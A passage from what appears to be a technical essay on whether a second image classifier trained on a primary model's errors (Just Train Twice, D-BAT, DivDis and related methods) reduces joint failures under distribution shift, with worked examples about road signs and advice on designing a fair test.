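Neither study counted joint failures, but the error rates put bounds on them. For two ordinary networks, the joint failure rate, averaged over seeds, is at least the product of their error rates. When both shortcuts were reversed in Li and colleagues' test, an ordinary pair would fail together on at least 51% of images on average. An ordinary network and one trained on one-epoch errors could fail together on at most 44%, because the second network fails on no more than that. In Alavi's version, an ordinary pair would fail together on at least 40% on average, and the complementary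 pair on at most 24%.

Error upweighting therefore appears to have reduced joint failures on the rarest combination of shortcuts, assuming the published error rates are typical of other seeds. The results for birds and for two-epoch errors are inconclusive because the possible ranges for the two kinds of pair overlap. Both studies also helped Just Train Twice by using validation images with shortcut labels to decide when to stop training its second network. Li and colleagues chose the ordinary network's stopping point in the same way, but Alavi did not.

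The groups that got worse show why new errors and joint failures need separate counts. With only the watermark reversed, upweighting raised the error rate on birds from 2.7% to 13.4%. The ordinary network fails on only 2.7% of these images, so the two networks can fail together on at most 2.7%, and at least 10.7% are new errors on images the ordinary network gets right. We can't tell whether this pair has more joint failures in this group than an ordinary pair would.

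Methods that don't target failures can increase errors even in the rarest group. In Li and colleagues' test, CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised the error rate on images with both shortcuts reversed from 71.6% to 89.9%. It greatly increased the network's reliance on backgrounds.

Li and colleagues also found a natural shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese. Adding a similar watermark to every test image reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76% to 49%. With Just Train Twice, five measures of reliance on watermarks, textures and backgrounds all got slightly worse. But Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer, so the result may not apply to a whole network trained on the first network's errors.

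### When one shortcut compensates for another

Alavi offers a simple explanation of why correcting for one shortcut can hurt some inputs and help others. In this linear model, each input has one true feature and several shortcuts, all of which point to one of two labels. A feature's salience is the logarithm of its odds of pointing to the correct label in training:

salience = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that it does. A feature that is right 50% of the time has a salience of 0, one that is right 73% of the time has a salience of 1, and one that is right 95% of the time has a salience of about 3.

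If the features are independent once the label is known, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds, so their logarithms add. With unlimited data, logistic regression (a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy) learns exactly this sum. It classifies an input correctly if the features that point to the correct label have more total salience than the features that point to the wrong one.

Suppose engineers randomise one shortcut in every training image, for example by swapping in random backgrounds. The shortcut becomes uninformative, so its salience falls to zero. This raises the total for inputs on which the shortcut was misleading and lowers it for inputs on which it was correct. The classifier starts to get an input of the second kind wrong if its total was positive but no larger than the lost salience.

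In one of Alavi's examples, the true feature predicts the correct label 80% of the time in training, and three shortcuts do so 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. The table gives the totals for inputs where the true feature is correct.

| Shortcuts that are reversed | Nothing randomised | First shortcut randomised | First two randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Second only | 2.7 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
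| All three | −4.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

At first, the classifier correctly classifies inputs with only the second shortcut reversed, because the first shortcut outweighs the second. Once the first shortcut is randomised, it no longer does so, and the classifier gets these inputs wrong. Randomising the second shortcut as well corrects the errors in every group, even though the third shortcut remains, because the true feature now outweighs it.

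The worst group is always the one in which every remaining shortcut is misleading. Its total is the true feature's salience minus the combined salience of the remaining shortcuts. Randomising another shortcut removes one of the subtracted terms, so the total can only rise. The worst group's accuracy therefore never falls, although it may not improve until engineers have randomised enough shortcuts. In the table, the first step raises the total from −4.0 to −1.0, but the classifier still gets every input in the group wrong.

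This matches the UrbanCars results for error upweighting, where a group with one reversed shortcut got worse and the group with both reversed improved. But the theorem is about randomising shortcuts, so it does not guarantee that error upweighting will protect the worst group. Alavi used AI tools to help draft and check the proofs, but the additive rule is simple enough to verify by hand.

### Tests on deep networks

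Alavi tested the theory on photographs of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut pointed to the correct label 95% of the time. An ordinary ResNet-18 correctly classified 99.2% of familiar images but none in its worst group. Randomising all four shortcuts raised accuracy in the worst group to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% that a network could reach using only the animals.

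The experiment covered all 16 ways of choosing which shortcuts to randomise, with five seeds for each. Randomising one more shortcut significantly changed a group's accuracy in 72.5% of 512 comparisons, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. When the newly randomised shortcut had pointed to the correct label and another shortcut remained reversed, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 percentage points.

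One prediction was that randomising another shortcut would make no difference in groups whose reversed shortcuts had all been dealt with already, but accuracy in these groups fell by 8.5 points. Alavi's explanation is that some animals were hard to recognise, and the network had been getting those images right only because of the shortcuts.

Just Train Twice reached only 0.2% accuracy in the worst group. Upweighting can help only if the training set contains relevant examples, and this set of 8,000 photographs had almost none. If four shortcuts are independent and each is wrong 5% of the time, the expected number of images with all four reversed is 8,000 × 0.05⁴, or 0.05, so about 95% of such training sets would contain none.

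In a further test with eight shortcuts, Alavi randomised only the first four. Accuracy then fell by 42.4 points on images where only some of the other four were reversed. Training the network to ignore known shortcuts had made it more dependent on the unknown ones.

The effect was smaller on the bird photographs, where the network had already been trained on ImageNet. Randomising the background reduced accuracy on images with a reversed watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark reduced accuracy on images with a reversed background from 91.9% to 86.2%. On images with both reversed, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when the background was randomised, 85.8% when the watermark was randomised, and 98.2% when both were.

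### A hypothetical complementary pair

The same arithmetic can show how a pair's joint failures depend on the shortcuts that remain, although Alavi did not study pairs of models. Suppose road signs have three independent features. Colour is a shortcut with a salience of 3, so it points to the correct label 95.3% of the time in training. Shape is the true feature, but it is hard to see in small photographs, so its salience is only 1 and it is right 73.1% of the time. The background is a second shortcut, with a salience of either 1.5 (right 81.8% of the time) or 0.5 (right 62.2%).

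Colour outweighs the other two features combined in both cases, so the primary model's answer always follows colour and is wrong on 4.7% of familiar inputs. With unlimited data, training with a new seed produces the same linear classifier, so both models in an ordinary pair fail on the same 4.7%.

AdaBoost puts half the weight on the primary model's errors. These are exactly the signs whose colour is misleading, so colour is right half the time in the reweighted data and its salience falls to zero. The second model then relies on the more salient of the other two features, which is the background if its salience is 1.5 and shape if the background's salience is 0.5.

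The features are independent, so the joint failure rate on familiar inputs is the product of the two models' error rates. It is 4.7% × 18.2% when the second model relies on the background and 4.7% × 26.9% when it relies on shape. In the table, a reversed shortcut always points to the wrong label, while shape remains as reliable as in training.

| Inputs | Ordinary pair | Second model relies on background | Second model relies on shape |
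|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4.7% | 0.87% | 1.28% |
| Only colour reversed | 100% | 18% | 27% |
| Only background reversed | 4.7% | 4.7% | 1.28% |
| Both reversed | 100% | 100% | 27% |

The pair that relies on colour and background looks better on familiar inputs. It also disagrees less often, on 21% of signs compared with 29%, so a car using it would slow down less. But when both shortcuts are reversed, it fails on every sign, as the ordinary pair does. The other pair fails together on only 27% of signs, which is the share whose shape is misleading.

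Testing with only colour reversed would also rank the two cases wrongly. The second model's training prepared it for this change, and the background predicts the label more reliably than shape does as long as its usual relationship to the label holds. An engineer who changed only the colours of the test signs would see joint failures fall from 100% to 18% and would not detect the remaining problem.

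Upweighting errors too little can also leave failures. Giving each error w times the weight of a success lowers colour's salience by ln w. AdaBoost's weight is about 20 here, just enough to reduce that salience from 3 to zero, whereas a weight of 9 leaves it at 0.8. A background salience of only 0.5 is then enough for the two shortcuts together to outweigh shape, so the pair fails on every sign when colour and background are both reversed. This pair would still look like an improvement on familiar inputs, where its joint failure rate is 2.6%, compared with 4.7% for the ordinary pair.

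### Limits of the linear model

The example depends on the primary model erring on exactly the inputs where one shortcut misleads it. If the primary model combined several weaker cues, it would err where several of them misled it at once. Upweighting those errors would change how the cues relate to one another, so the second model could not simply add up their separate saliences.

The comparison also favours upweighting, because every ordinary pair in the example consists of two identical classifiers. Real networks with different seeds can make different errors, so an ordinary pair would usually have some protection against failing together even without upweighting.

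A deep network might also gain less from upweighting, because it may make few training errors to upweight and the effect of the weights can fade. Even deliberate changes to the images can have weaker effects than the theory predicts. In simulations where Alavi edited half of the training inputs, only 35% of the predicted declines in accuracy occurred.

Salience measures only how reliable a feature is. Deep networks have a simplicity bias, so salience could underestimate how much an easily learned feature such as colour influences them.

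Real features are rarely independent. *MiMu* (2025), which tested a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, suggests that combining a strong shortcut with a weak one may make a model rely less on the strong one. It describes the effects of such interactions as unknown. Additive predictions worked very well in Alavi's cat and dog experiment, but the four shortcuts were separate marks, and the experimenter controlled their relationship to the label. On a real road, low sun might fade a sign's colour, hide its outline and wash out the background at once.

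## When does training on failures carry over to new conditions?

The strongest evidence in favour of error upweighting comes from Just Train Twice, the method that did badly when only one of two shortcuts was reversed. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, designed it for subpopulation shifts in which a rare kind of training example becomes common. It has four steps:

1. Train a network in the usual way, but stop early, before it has memorised every example.
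2. Collect the training examples that this network gets wrong.
3. Build a new training set that contains each of those examples λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a fresh network on the new set.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the bird photographs and celebrity faces from earlier sections, the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, and online comments labeled as toxic or not. Each dataset has a known shortcut, such as the background behind a bird or a negation in a sentence. They grouped the test examples by label and shortcut and recorded the lowest group accuracy.

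| Data | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, Just Train Twice | Average, ordinary | Average, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| Faces | 47.2% | 81.1% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| Sentence pairs | 67.9% | 72.6% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| Comments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 16 points on average. This matters for deployment because a network's overall error rate cannot exceed its error rate in the worst group if only the proportions of the groups change.

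Rare groups were overrepresented among the first network's errors. The network misclassified 87.5% of the photographs of waterbirds on land, which made up 1.2% of the bird photographs but 19.1% of the errors. With a λ of 50, these photographs would make up about 14% of the new training set.

When Liu and colleagues replaced every example in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy on the birds fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The second network therefore benefited from training on more photographs of birds against unusual backgrounds, whether or not the first network had misclassified those photographs.

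### Other ways to use a weak model's mistakes

In an earlier method, Learning from Failure, the first network's loss function favours easy examples so that it learns the shortcut and little else. The two networks train at the same time, and each example's weight in training the second network is the first network's share of their combined loss on that example. Suppose the second network gives the correct label a probability of 50%. If the first gives it 10%, the weight is 0.77, and if the first gives it 99%, the weight is 0.01. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, this method's worst-group accuracy was 78.0% on the birds, 77.2% on the faces, 70.2% on the sentence pairs and 58.8% on the comments. It did better than ordinary training on all four datasets but did not beat Just Train Twice on any of them.

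Keeping the list of failures fixed also seems to help. While training the second network, Liu and colleagues periodically replaced the list with that network's current errors. Worst-group accuracy on the birds was 88.6% when they replaced it every 50 epochs, but 77.1% when they replaced it every 10 epochs and 72.1% every 20. This favours the complementary design, in which the second model learns from a finished model's failures rather than its own.

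### What the gains imply for a pair

Liu and colleagues used the first network only to find examples and evaluated only the second, so they did not measure how often the two fail together. As with UrbanCars, the error rates still limit how often joint failures can occur. Two ordinary networks fail together, on average, at a rate of at least the square of the ordinary network's error rate, while a complementary pair fails together at most as often as its second network fails. The table gives both limits for the group where the ordinary network does worst.

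| Data | Ordinary pair fails together on at least | Complementary pair fails together on at most |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 7.5% | 13.3% |
| Faces | 27.9% | 18.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 10.3% | 27.4% |
| Comments | 18.1% | 30.7% |

If the published error rates are typical of other seeds, the complementary pair must have fewer joint failures than the ordinary pair on the faces dataset. On the other three datasets, the ranges of possible joint failure rates overlap, so the error rates don't prove an improvement. An improvement is still plausible there, because the ordinary networks probably share the shortcut and so fail together much more often than the minimum their error rates allow.

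The second network also makes new errors on familiar inputs. On the faces, its average error rate is 12.0%, compared with 4.4% for the first network, so on at least 7.6% of the images it must be wrong where the first network is right.

### Tuning and data balancing

These gains depended on having group labels for the validation examples. Training used no group labels, but Liu and colleagues chose the settings, including λ and when to stop training the first network, by worst-group accuracy on those examples. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on the birds and 40.6% on the faces. Both are below the first table's figures for the ordinary network, whose settings they had chosen using group labels.

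The labelled set can be small. With 119 labelled bird photographs for validation, worst-group accuracy was 86.9%, though it dropped to 76.0% with half as many. But someone must already suspect that the background matters to label it. For a shift that nobody anticipated, the results with settings chosen by average accuracy are the more realistic guide.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on the same four datasets. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. They also tested much simpler methods, such as sampling each class equally often during training. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets.

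| Training | Group labels used in training? | Settings chosen with group labels | Settings chosen without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Equal sampling of classes | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Equal sampling of groups | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Discarding examples until groups are equal | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |

Just Train Twice was barely better than ordinary training, and sampling classes equally did at least as well without a first network. Just Train Twice gained the most on the comments, going from 61.3% to 67.8%, but sampling classes equally reached 67.5% there.

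Results on the bird photographs suggest why class balancing can replace error upweighting. Only 23% of the training photographs show waterbirds. Liu and colleagues found that the share of waterbirds on water was 2.4 times as high in the error set as in the training data, so they made up about half of the error set, even though the background indicates the right answer in all of them. The first network probably misclassified so many because waterbirds are rare. Removing these examples from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so they helped too. Much of the apparent learning from shortcut failures may therefore be a correction for class imbalance.

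The two studies differ most on the face images. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training reached 79.7% accuracy in the worst group, and Just Train Twice reached 75.6% with large variation between runs. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training reached 47.2%. Part of the difference could come from Idrissi and colleagues' wider search for settings, which gave their best ordinary network a strong penalty on large parameters.

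This removes the one conclusive result for a pair. Two ordinary networks with a worst-group error rate of 20.3% could fail together on as little as 4.1% of that group, while the complementary pair could fail together on as much as 20.3%. The evidence that the complementary pair fails together less often on the faces therefore depends on comparing it with ordinary networks that were far from the best available.

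### Do the failures have to include the change?

Upweighting the primary model's observed failures might carry over to new conditions when those failures already involve the factor that later changes. Upweighting failures on sun-bleached signs, for example, would then help prepare the complementary model for a sunnier region, but upweighting failures on half-hidden signs would not.

Liu and colleagues' results fit this idea loosely. For the birds, the worst group was about 16 times as common among the errors as in the training data. The ratio was about 10 for the faces and 9 for the comments, but only about 2 for the sentence pairs. The sentence pairs also gained the least, 4.7 points, and Idrissi and colleagues found no gain on them at all. Having relevant examples in the error set is apparently not enough if they make up only 2% of it. But four datasets are too few to establish a trend,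 and the faces gained far more than the birds despite their lower ratio.

Removing the relevant examples is a more direct test. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained networks on the paired digits and vehicles, where the vehicle determines the correct label, and varied how many training images broke the usual pairing. They then tested the networks on images with digits and vehicles paired at random. When no training image broke the pairing, Just Train Twice did no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose as more training images broke the pairing, and eventually matched that of a method that had also seen unlabelled test inputs.

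This fits the hypothesis well, because a network that relies on the digits makes almost no errors to upweight when the pairing is perfect. The method's failure on Alavi's cats and dogs also fits, because that training set had almost no examples from the worst group.

The same pattern can appear without upweighting. In *Learning Diverse Representations for Fast Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, Pace, Russo and Shanahan (2020) used coloured digits whose colour matched the label 85% of the time and whose shape matched it 75% of the time. They trained two networks together and penalised any overlap in their internal signals beyond what the label explained. When only shape remained informative, the better network was right 69.8% of the time, compared with 50.3% for ordinary training and a ceiling of 75%. The training data already contained many digits on which colour and shape disagreed. Pace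 and colleagues also used labelled examples from the new conditions to choose between the networks, so this is not strictly a test on unseen inputs.

None of these experiments covers error upweighting under a domain shift. Liu and colleagues suggest trying their method on domain shifts but report results only for changes in the proportions of known groups.

### Making models disagree on new inputs

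If the labelled failures lack the relevant factor, unlabelled inputs from the new conditions may supply it. A car company could photograph thousands of snowy signs without labelling them, then train a second classifier that fits the old labelled photographs but gives different answers from the first on the snowy ones. If the first classifier relies on colour, the second has to use another feature that also works on the old photographs.

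Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, call their version D-BAT. It trains the first network normally, then trains the second on the usual loss plus a penalty for agreement on unlabelled inputs. With two classes, if the networks give class 1 the probabilities p and q, the penalty for one input is

−ln(p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q).

The expression in brackets is the chance that two labels, one drawn from each network's probabilities, would differ. If both networks give "stop sign" 90%, the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives it 10% instead, the penalty falls to 0.20.

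Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains two output layers on top of one shared network and makes their answers on the unlabelled inputs statistically independent, so that knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other. Lee and colleagues chose independence because a network could disagree completely with another by using the same feature and reversing every answer. DivDis then uses a few labels from the new conditions, usually 16, to pick the better output layer. An engineer who wants a pair could skip this step and install both.

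Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on natural photographs and on three artificial datasets in which a shortcut predicted every training label. One natural task involved a domain shift, because the networks had to find tumours in tissue images from hospitals not in the training data. The table gives the error rate of the better network in each D-BAT pair, which is the upper limit on how often both networks fail together. For an ordinary pair, the minimum rate of failing together is again the square of its error rate.

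| Test | Ordinary network's error rate | Ordinary pair fails together on at least | D-BAT pair fails together on at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with random colours | 87.7% | 76.9% | 9.8% |
| Clothes paired with random digits | 47.1% | 22.2% | 5.2% |
| Vehicles paired with random digits | 50.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% |
| Tumours, new hospital | 19.7% | 3.9% | 6.9% |

D-BAT must have reduced joint failures by a wide margin on the first two datasets. The vehicle result is almost as strong in practice, because nearly all ordinary networks rely on the digits there and so fail together on about half of the images. The tumour result is inconclusive for joint failures, although D-BAT cut the error rate by almost two thirds. D-BAT made almost no difference on pictures of everyday objects in a new style.

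The unlabelled inputs in these tests came from the test distribution. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried related inputs that did not appear in the test. When the unlabelled inputs were other kinds of clothing, the D-BAT network's error rate rose from 5.2% to 11.0%, still well below the ordinary pair's minimum. When they were frogs, cats and other objects instead of cars and trucks, it rose from 26.7% to 42.0%. For the tumours, the error rate was 11.2% with images from a different hospital. The unlabelled inputs therefore don't have to match the new conditions exactly, but the benefit can shrink considerably when they don't.

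DivDis showed a similar advantage on the birds after Lee and colleagues removed every training photograph with an unusual background. Its better output was right 82.4% of the time in the worst group, compared with 36.0% for the better of two ordinary networks, chosen by the same procedure. The DivDis pair could therefore fail together on at most 17.6% of any group. Two ordinary networks would fail together on an average of at least 41% of the group where they do worst, if that group is the same for both.

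DivDis also depended less on group labels. On the original bird dataset, using average accuracy instead of group labels to choose its settings lowered worst-group accuracy only from 85.6% to 81.0%. But DivDis wasn't uniformly better than Just Train Twice. On the faces, it reached 55.0% either way, while Just Train Twice reached 81.1% when group labels guided its settings.

### Which inputs, and which network?

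Disagreement helps only if the unlabelled inputs separate the shortcut from the label. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studies how much this matters by measuring the share r of unlabelled inputs on which the shortcut still gives the right answer. If r is 1, a classifier that uses the shortcut and one that uses the true feature agree on all of these inputs, so rewarding disagreement cannot distinguish them.

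D-BAT works best when r is 0, and DivDis works best when r is one half. D-BAT trains the second model to disagree with the first on every unlabelled input. With two classes, a model that did so would be right exactly where the shortcut is wrong, which is everywhere only if r is 0. DivDis trains the models to give independent answers, which with balanced classes means disagreeing on half of the inputs. The true rule disagrees with the shortcut that often when r is one half. Benoit and colleagues proved both results for a simple two-dimensional problem. They found the same pattern on the paired digits and vehicles, where accuracy fell by up to 30 points as r moved away from each method's best value.

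An engineer can't measure r without labels, and a low joint failure rate won't reveal the mistake. Suppose a colour-based classifier is right on half of the snowy signs and the second model disagrees with it on all of them. The two models never fail together in snow, but each is right only half the time.

A network can satisfy the penalty even more easily by detecting new inputs and changing its answers on them. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that their method fails when telling new inputs from old ones is easier than learning a different feature. For example, a second classifier could rely on colour but reverse its answer whenever it detects snow. It would fit the old photographs perfectly and disagree with the first classifier in snow, but it would have learned no more about snowy signs than the first.

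Classifiers can also be diverse without any of them being accurate. Suppose two snowy signs are both stop signs. One classifier might call only the first a stop sign, another only the second, and a third neither. Any two classifiers agree on at most one sign, so they are as diverse as DivDis requires, but none is right more than half the time. Benoit and colleagues proved that this can happen for any number of inputs n, with as many as 2n − 1 classifiers. To do better, the learning method must already favour a useful feature.

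Their experiments support this. They trained D-BAT and DivDis with many combinations of network design and pretraining. On the bird and everyday-object datasets, replacing the best combination with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and no combination was best on both. Adding more models didn't make up for the wrong choice. With the second-best combination on the bird dataset, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% whether it trained two models or five.

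Benoit and colleagues could even control which network succeeded by changing the unlabelled inputs. They built two sets of images with the same labelled training data. The pattern that a simple fully connected network tends to learn was always misleading in one set, and the pattern that a ResNet-18 tends to learn was always misleading in the other.

| Always misleading in the unlabelled images | Fully connected network with D-BAT | ResNet-18 with D-BAT |
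|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network's preferred pattern | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-18's preferred pattern | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. D-BAT worked when the new inputs exposed the first model's shortcut and nearly failed when they exposed the other network's shortcut. The hypothesis about failures therefore applies here in a different form, in which the inputs must include cases where the feature that the primary model uses gives the wrong answer, but need not be labelled as failures.

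Even suitable inputs may change only a few models. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, trained ensembles of 100 networks on coloured shapes whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label. Without a reward for disagreement, every network relied on colour. With each of five such rewards, applied to real images in which the features varied separately, between 84% and 99% of the networks still relied mainly on colour. At 84%, about seven in ten pairs of networks would both rely mainly on colour. The reward that produced the 84% result also lowered average accuracy on familiar images from 100% to 73%.

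Scimeca and colleagues wanted to avoid collecting new images. They trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, on the original data and stopped before it copied the training distribution exactly. The model produced some combinations of features that the training data lacked, such as a heart in a new colour. When these images replaced the real ones, between 89% and 96% of the networks still relied on colour. The generated images were therefore nearly as useful as real ones, but neither kind got most of the networks to rely on another feature.

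### When a shortcut disappears and when it reverses

A second model that uses a better feature may still not improve the combined system, depending on how the shift affects the shortcut. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) paired an ordinary network with one trained, by methods other than error upweighting, to avoid shortcuts. They adjusted each network's confidence to match its accuracy on familiar inputs, then averaged the two predictions. Over 11 natural shifts, the ordinary networks were right 65.2% of the time, the robust ones 72.3% and the combinations 74.5%. The combinations were also the most accurate on familiar inputs, at 90.3%.

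The combination did worse than the robust network alone on three artificial shifts that reversed the shortcut. Adding saliences, as in the earlier road-sign example, explains why. Suppose shape has a salience of 1 and points to the correct label, and colour has a salience of 3. If snow hides the colour, the total is 1 and the combined answer is right. If the colour points to the wrong label, the total is 1 − 3 = −2 and the combined answer is wrong. The two classifiers still disagree in that case, so it is not a joint failure.

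## What would a convincing test look like?

A convincing test would compare how often a complementary pair and an ordinary pair fail together on kinds of input not used in training or tuning. The closest experiments did only part of this. Ross and colleagues, for example, tested AdaBoost on unusual inputs, but they tuned it on other unusual inputs and did not report joint failures.

In the road-sign example, the engineers would first train a primary model on photographs of dry streets in several towns. They would then leave it unchanged, because further training could remove the failures they are about to record. They would run it on held-out photographs from the same towns and train a complementary model with extra weight on the signs the primary model got wrong. The final test would use conditions they had kept out of every earlier step, such as snow, fog, sun-bleached signs and roads in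 another country.

The engineers can test subpopulation shifts without new photographs. If they label each familiar test photograph by kind, such as day or night, they can calculate the joint failure rate for any mixture of those kinds. They should report these results separately from results for snow or fog, because good results at night are weak evidence about performance in snow.

Pooling easy and hard inputs can also make two models' failures look more dependent than they are, as in the earlier example of day and night signs. Nogueira and colleagues scored ordinary tests and edge cases separately for this reason.

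### Keeping the test conditions unseen

Knowledge of a shift can influence training even if no test images are used in it. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes this problem in research on VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images in which the common answers change between training and test. Most published methods relied on knowing how the shift was built. Researchers also used the shifted test set to choose between models, and measured performance on familiar inputs only after retraining on different, more balanced data. To avoid these problems, the people who tune the road-sign classifiers should not know which shifts the test will include, and the results for dry and snowy signs should come from the same trained networks.

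The engineers still need a way to choose how heavily to weight each failure and when to stop training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for handling new conditions is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings. One option it describes is to hold out each known condition in turn. With photographs from five towns, the engineers could train five times for each candidate weight, leaving out a different town each time, and keep the weight that produced the fewest joint failures in the left-out towns. This assumes that the final test conditions differ from the towns in roughly the way the towns differ from one another, which is doubtful for snow.

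Tuning on the test condition can at most show what a method might achieve, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to disclose such tuning. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) applies the same standard to subpopulation shifts. If a method supposedly needs no group labels, choosing its settings by worst-group accuracy gives it information it should not have. Just Train Twice owed much of its success to settings chosen this way.

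The ordinary partner needs to be tuned as carefully as the complementary one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for each of nine training methods in each test condition, and found that ordinary training did as well as methods designed for new conditions. Because a lucky search can make one method beat another, they repeated the whole study three times, including the search for settings, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

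### Four second models

Comparing the complementary model with an ordinary second model shows whether the whole procedure helps, but not why. Two more second models, used as controls, can distinguish between the possible explanations. All four second models should train on the same photographs, including the held-out ones used to find the failures.

| Second model | Examples with extra weight | Explanation to accept if it does as well as the complementary model |
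|---|---|---|
| Complementary | The primary model's failures | |
| Ordinary | None | A new seed and the added photographs |
| Randomly weighted | An equal number of random examples | Uneven weighting of any kind |
| Trained on another model's failures | The failures of a different primary model | A general emphasis on hard examples |

Upweighting any examples, even random ones, could push the second model away from the primary model. The random examples should come from the same classes as the failures. Otherwise, the complementary model could do better only because upweighting failures corrected an imbalance between classes, as it may have done in the bird photographs.

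For the last control, the engineers train another primary model with a new seed, collect its failures, and use them to train a partner for the original primary model. Any model's failures will include many signs that are hard for every model. If this partner prevents as many joint failures as the complementary model does, the benefit comes from training on hard signs rather than on the original primary model's particular mistakes. That would still be useful, since one partner could then serve many primary models.

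This control loses power if the two sets of failures are nearly the same. The two ResNet-152 networks that Yan and colleagues compared shared about three quarters of their failures, so only about a quarter of each network's errors could distinguish the two treatments. Experimenters should report how much the sets overlap.

The last control requires no additional training if the engineers repeat the experiment with several primary models. With ten primary models and their ten complementary partners, they can pair every primary model with every partner, which gives 10 matched pairs and 90 mismatched ones. Both groups contain the same networks in equal proportions, so a difference in average accuracy cannot explain a difference in joint failures. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the engineers can reassign the partners at random many times and count how often a random assignment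 produces as few joint failures as the true one.

### Matching accuracy

Comparisons with the other controls don't have this built-in balance. Suppose the primary model has an error rate of 10% and the engineers compare these two partners:

| Partner | Partner's error rate | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Complementary | 20% | 5% | 20% |

The complementary partner reduces joint failures by one percentage point but adds 12 points to the share of signs that exactly one model gets wrong. With two classes, the models disagree on exactly these signs, so the car would slow down for one sign in five instead of one in twelve.

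A car with the ordinary pair could get nearly the same benefit by slowing down for more signs at random. Its two classifiers agree on 92% of signs. If it also slowed down for enough of these, chosen at random, to bring the total to 20% of all signs, it would catch 13% of the joint failures and lower their rate from 6% to 5.2%. Choosing the signs on which the classifiers were least confident would probably catch more. The complementary pair's reduction from 6% to 5% is therefore unimpressive, even if it is real.

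Joint failures can also become less common because the second model is more accurate. To separate this from complementarity, the engineers can choose when to stop training the second models so that their error rates on familiar inputs are similar. They should report the error rates in snow but not match them, because that would mean tuning on the test condition. If they can't match the models on familiar inputs, they can let both cars slow down equally often and compare the remaining joint failures.

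### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that corrects for accuracy, called error consistency. Let o be the share of inputs on which two models are both right or both wrong, and let c be the share expected if their errors were independent. For error rates e1 and e2,

c = (1 − e1)(1 − e2) + e1e2,

κ = (o − c) / (1 − c).

A κ of 1 means the models fail on exactly the same inputs, 0 means their failures overlap as much as chance would produce, and a negative value means they overlap less than that. In the table above, κ is 0.56 for the ordinary pair and 0.23 for the complementary one.

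Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet photographs, using altered images such as line drawings and silhouettes. The networks were highly consistent with one another even when their designs differed, with κ reaching 0.79 for one such pair. Consistency can also be low. On images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, κ was 0.07 between people and a ResNet-50, compared with 0.33 between people. None of the networks was trained to complement another.

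For two equally accurate models, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ as if it were the fraction of inputs on which the second model copies whether the first is right or wrong. On the remaining inputs, the second model would succeed or fail at random at its usual rate. The ordinary pair's successes and failures overlap as much as if one model copied the other on 56% of inputs.

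κ is harder to interpret when the models' accuracies differ. If the second model has a 20% error rate and the primary model has 10%, κ can't exceed 0.62, even if the second model fails on every sign that the primary model gets wrong. If only one model makes errors, κ is zero. If both models are always wrong, as the two digit readers were on swapped digits, κ is undefined.

Measured values of κ are also noisy. Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test inputs with replacement and recalculates κ each time. In their simulations, 95% intervals still spanned about 0.2 with 400 inputs. They recommend using at least 1,000 inputs, with accuracies near 75% and no higher than 90%. When they reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 networks with human observers, every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

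For the ordinary pair in the example, 1,000 inputs would give a 95% interval for error consistency (κ) of roughly 0.47 to 0.64. That is precise enough to distinguish it from the complementary pair's 0.23, but despite this large difference in κ, the complementary pair's joint failure rate is only one percentage point lower. Error consistency is useful for describing how two models' mistakes relate, but the test should be judged on joint failures.

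### How many inputs?

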